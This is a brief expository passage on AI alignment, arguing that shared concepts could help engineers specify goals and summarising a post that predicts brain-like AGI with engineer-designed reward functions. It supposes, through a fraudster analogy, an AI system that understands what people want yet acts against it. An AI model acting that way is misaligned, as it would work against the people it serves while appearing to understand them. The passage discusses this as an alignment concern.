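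Shared concepts would help people specify a goal. If a system has a concept of human welfare that matches ours, engineers may be able to refer to it instead of listing everything it includes. But a system could understand what people want without pursuing it, just as a fraudster can understand what a victim wants and still act against it.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* predicts that engineers will imitate the part of the brain that learns and plans, but replace the part that calculates rewards with a reward function of their own. Even a system modeled on the brain could therefore learn much as people do without sharing their hunger, fear or affection.
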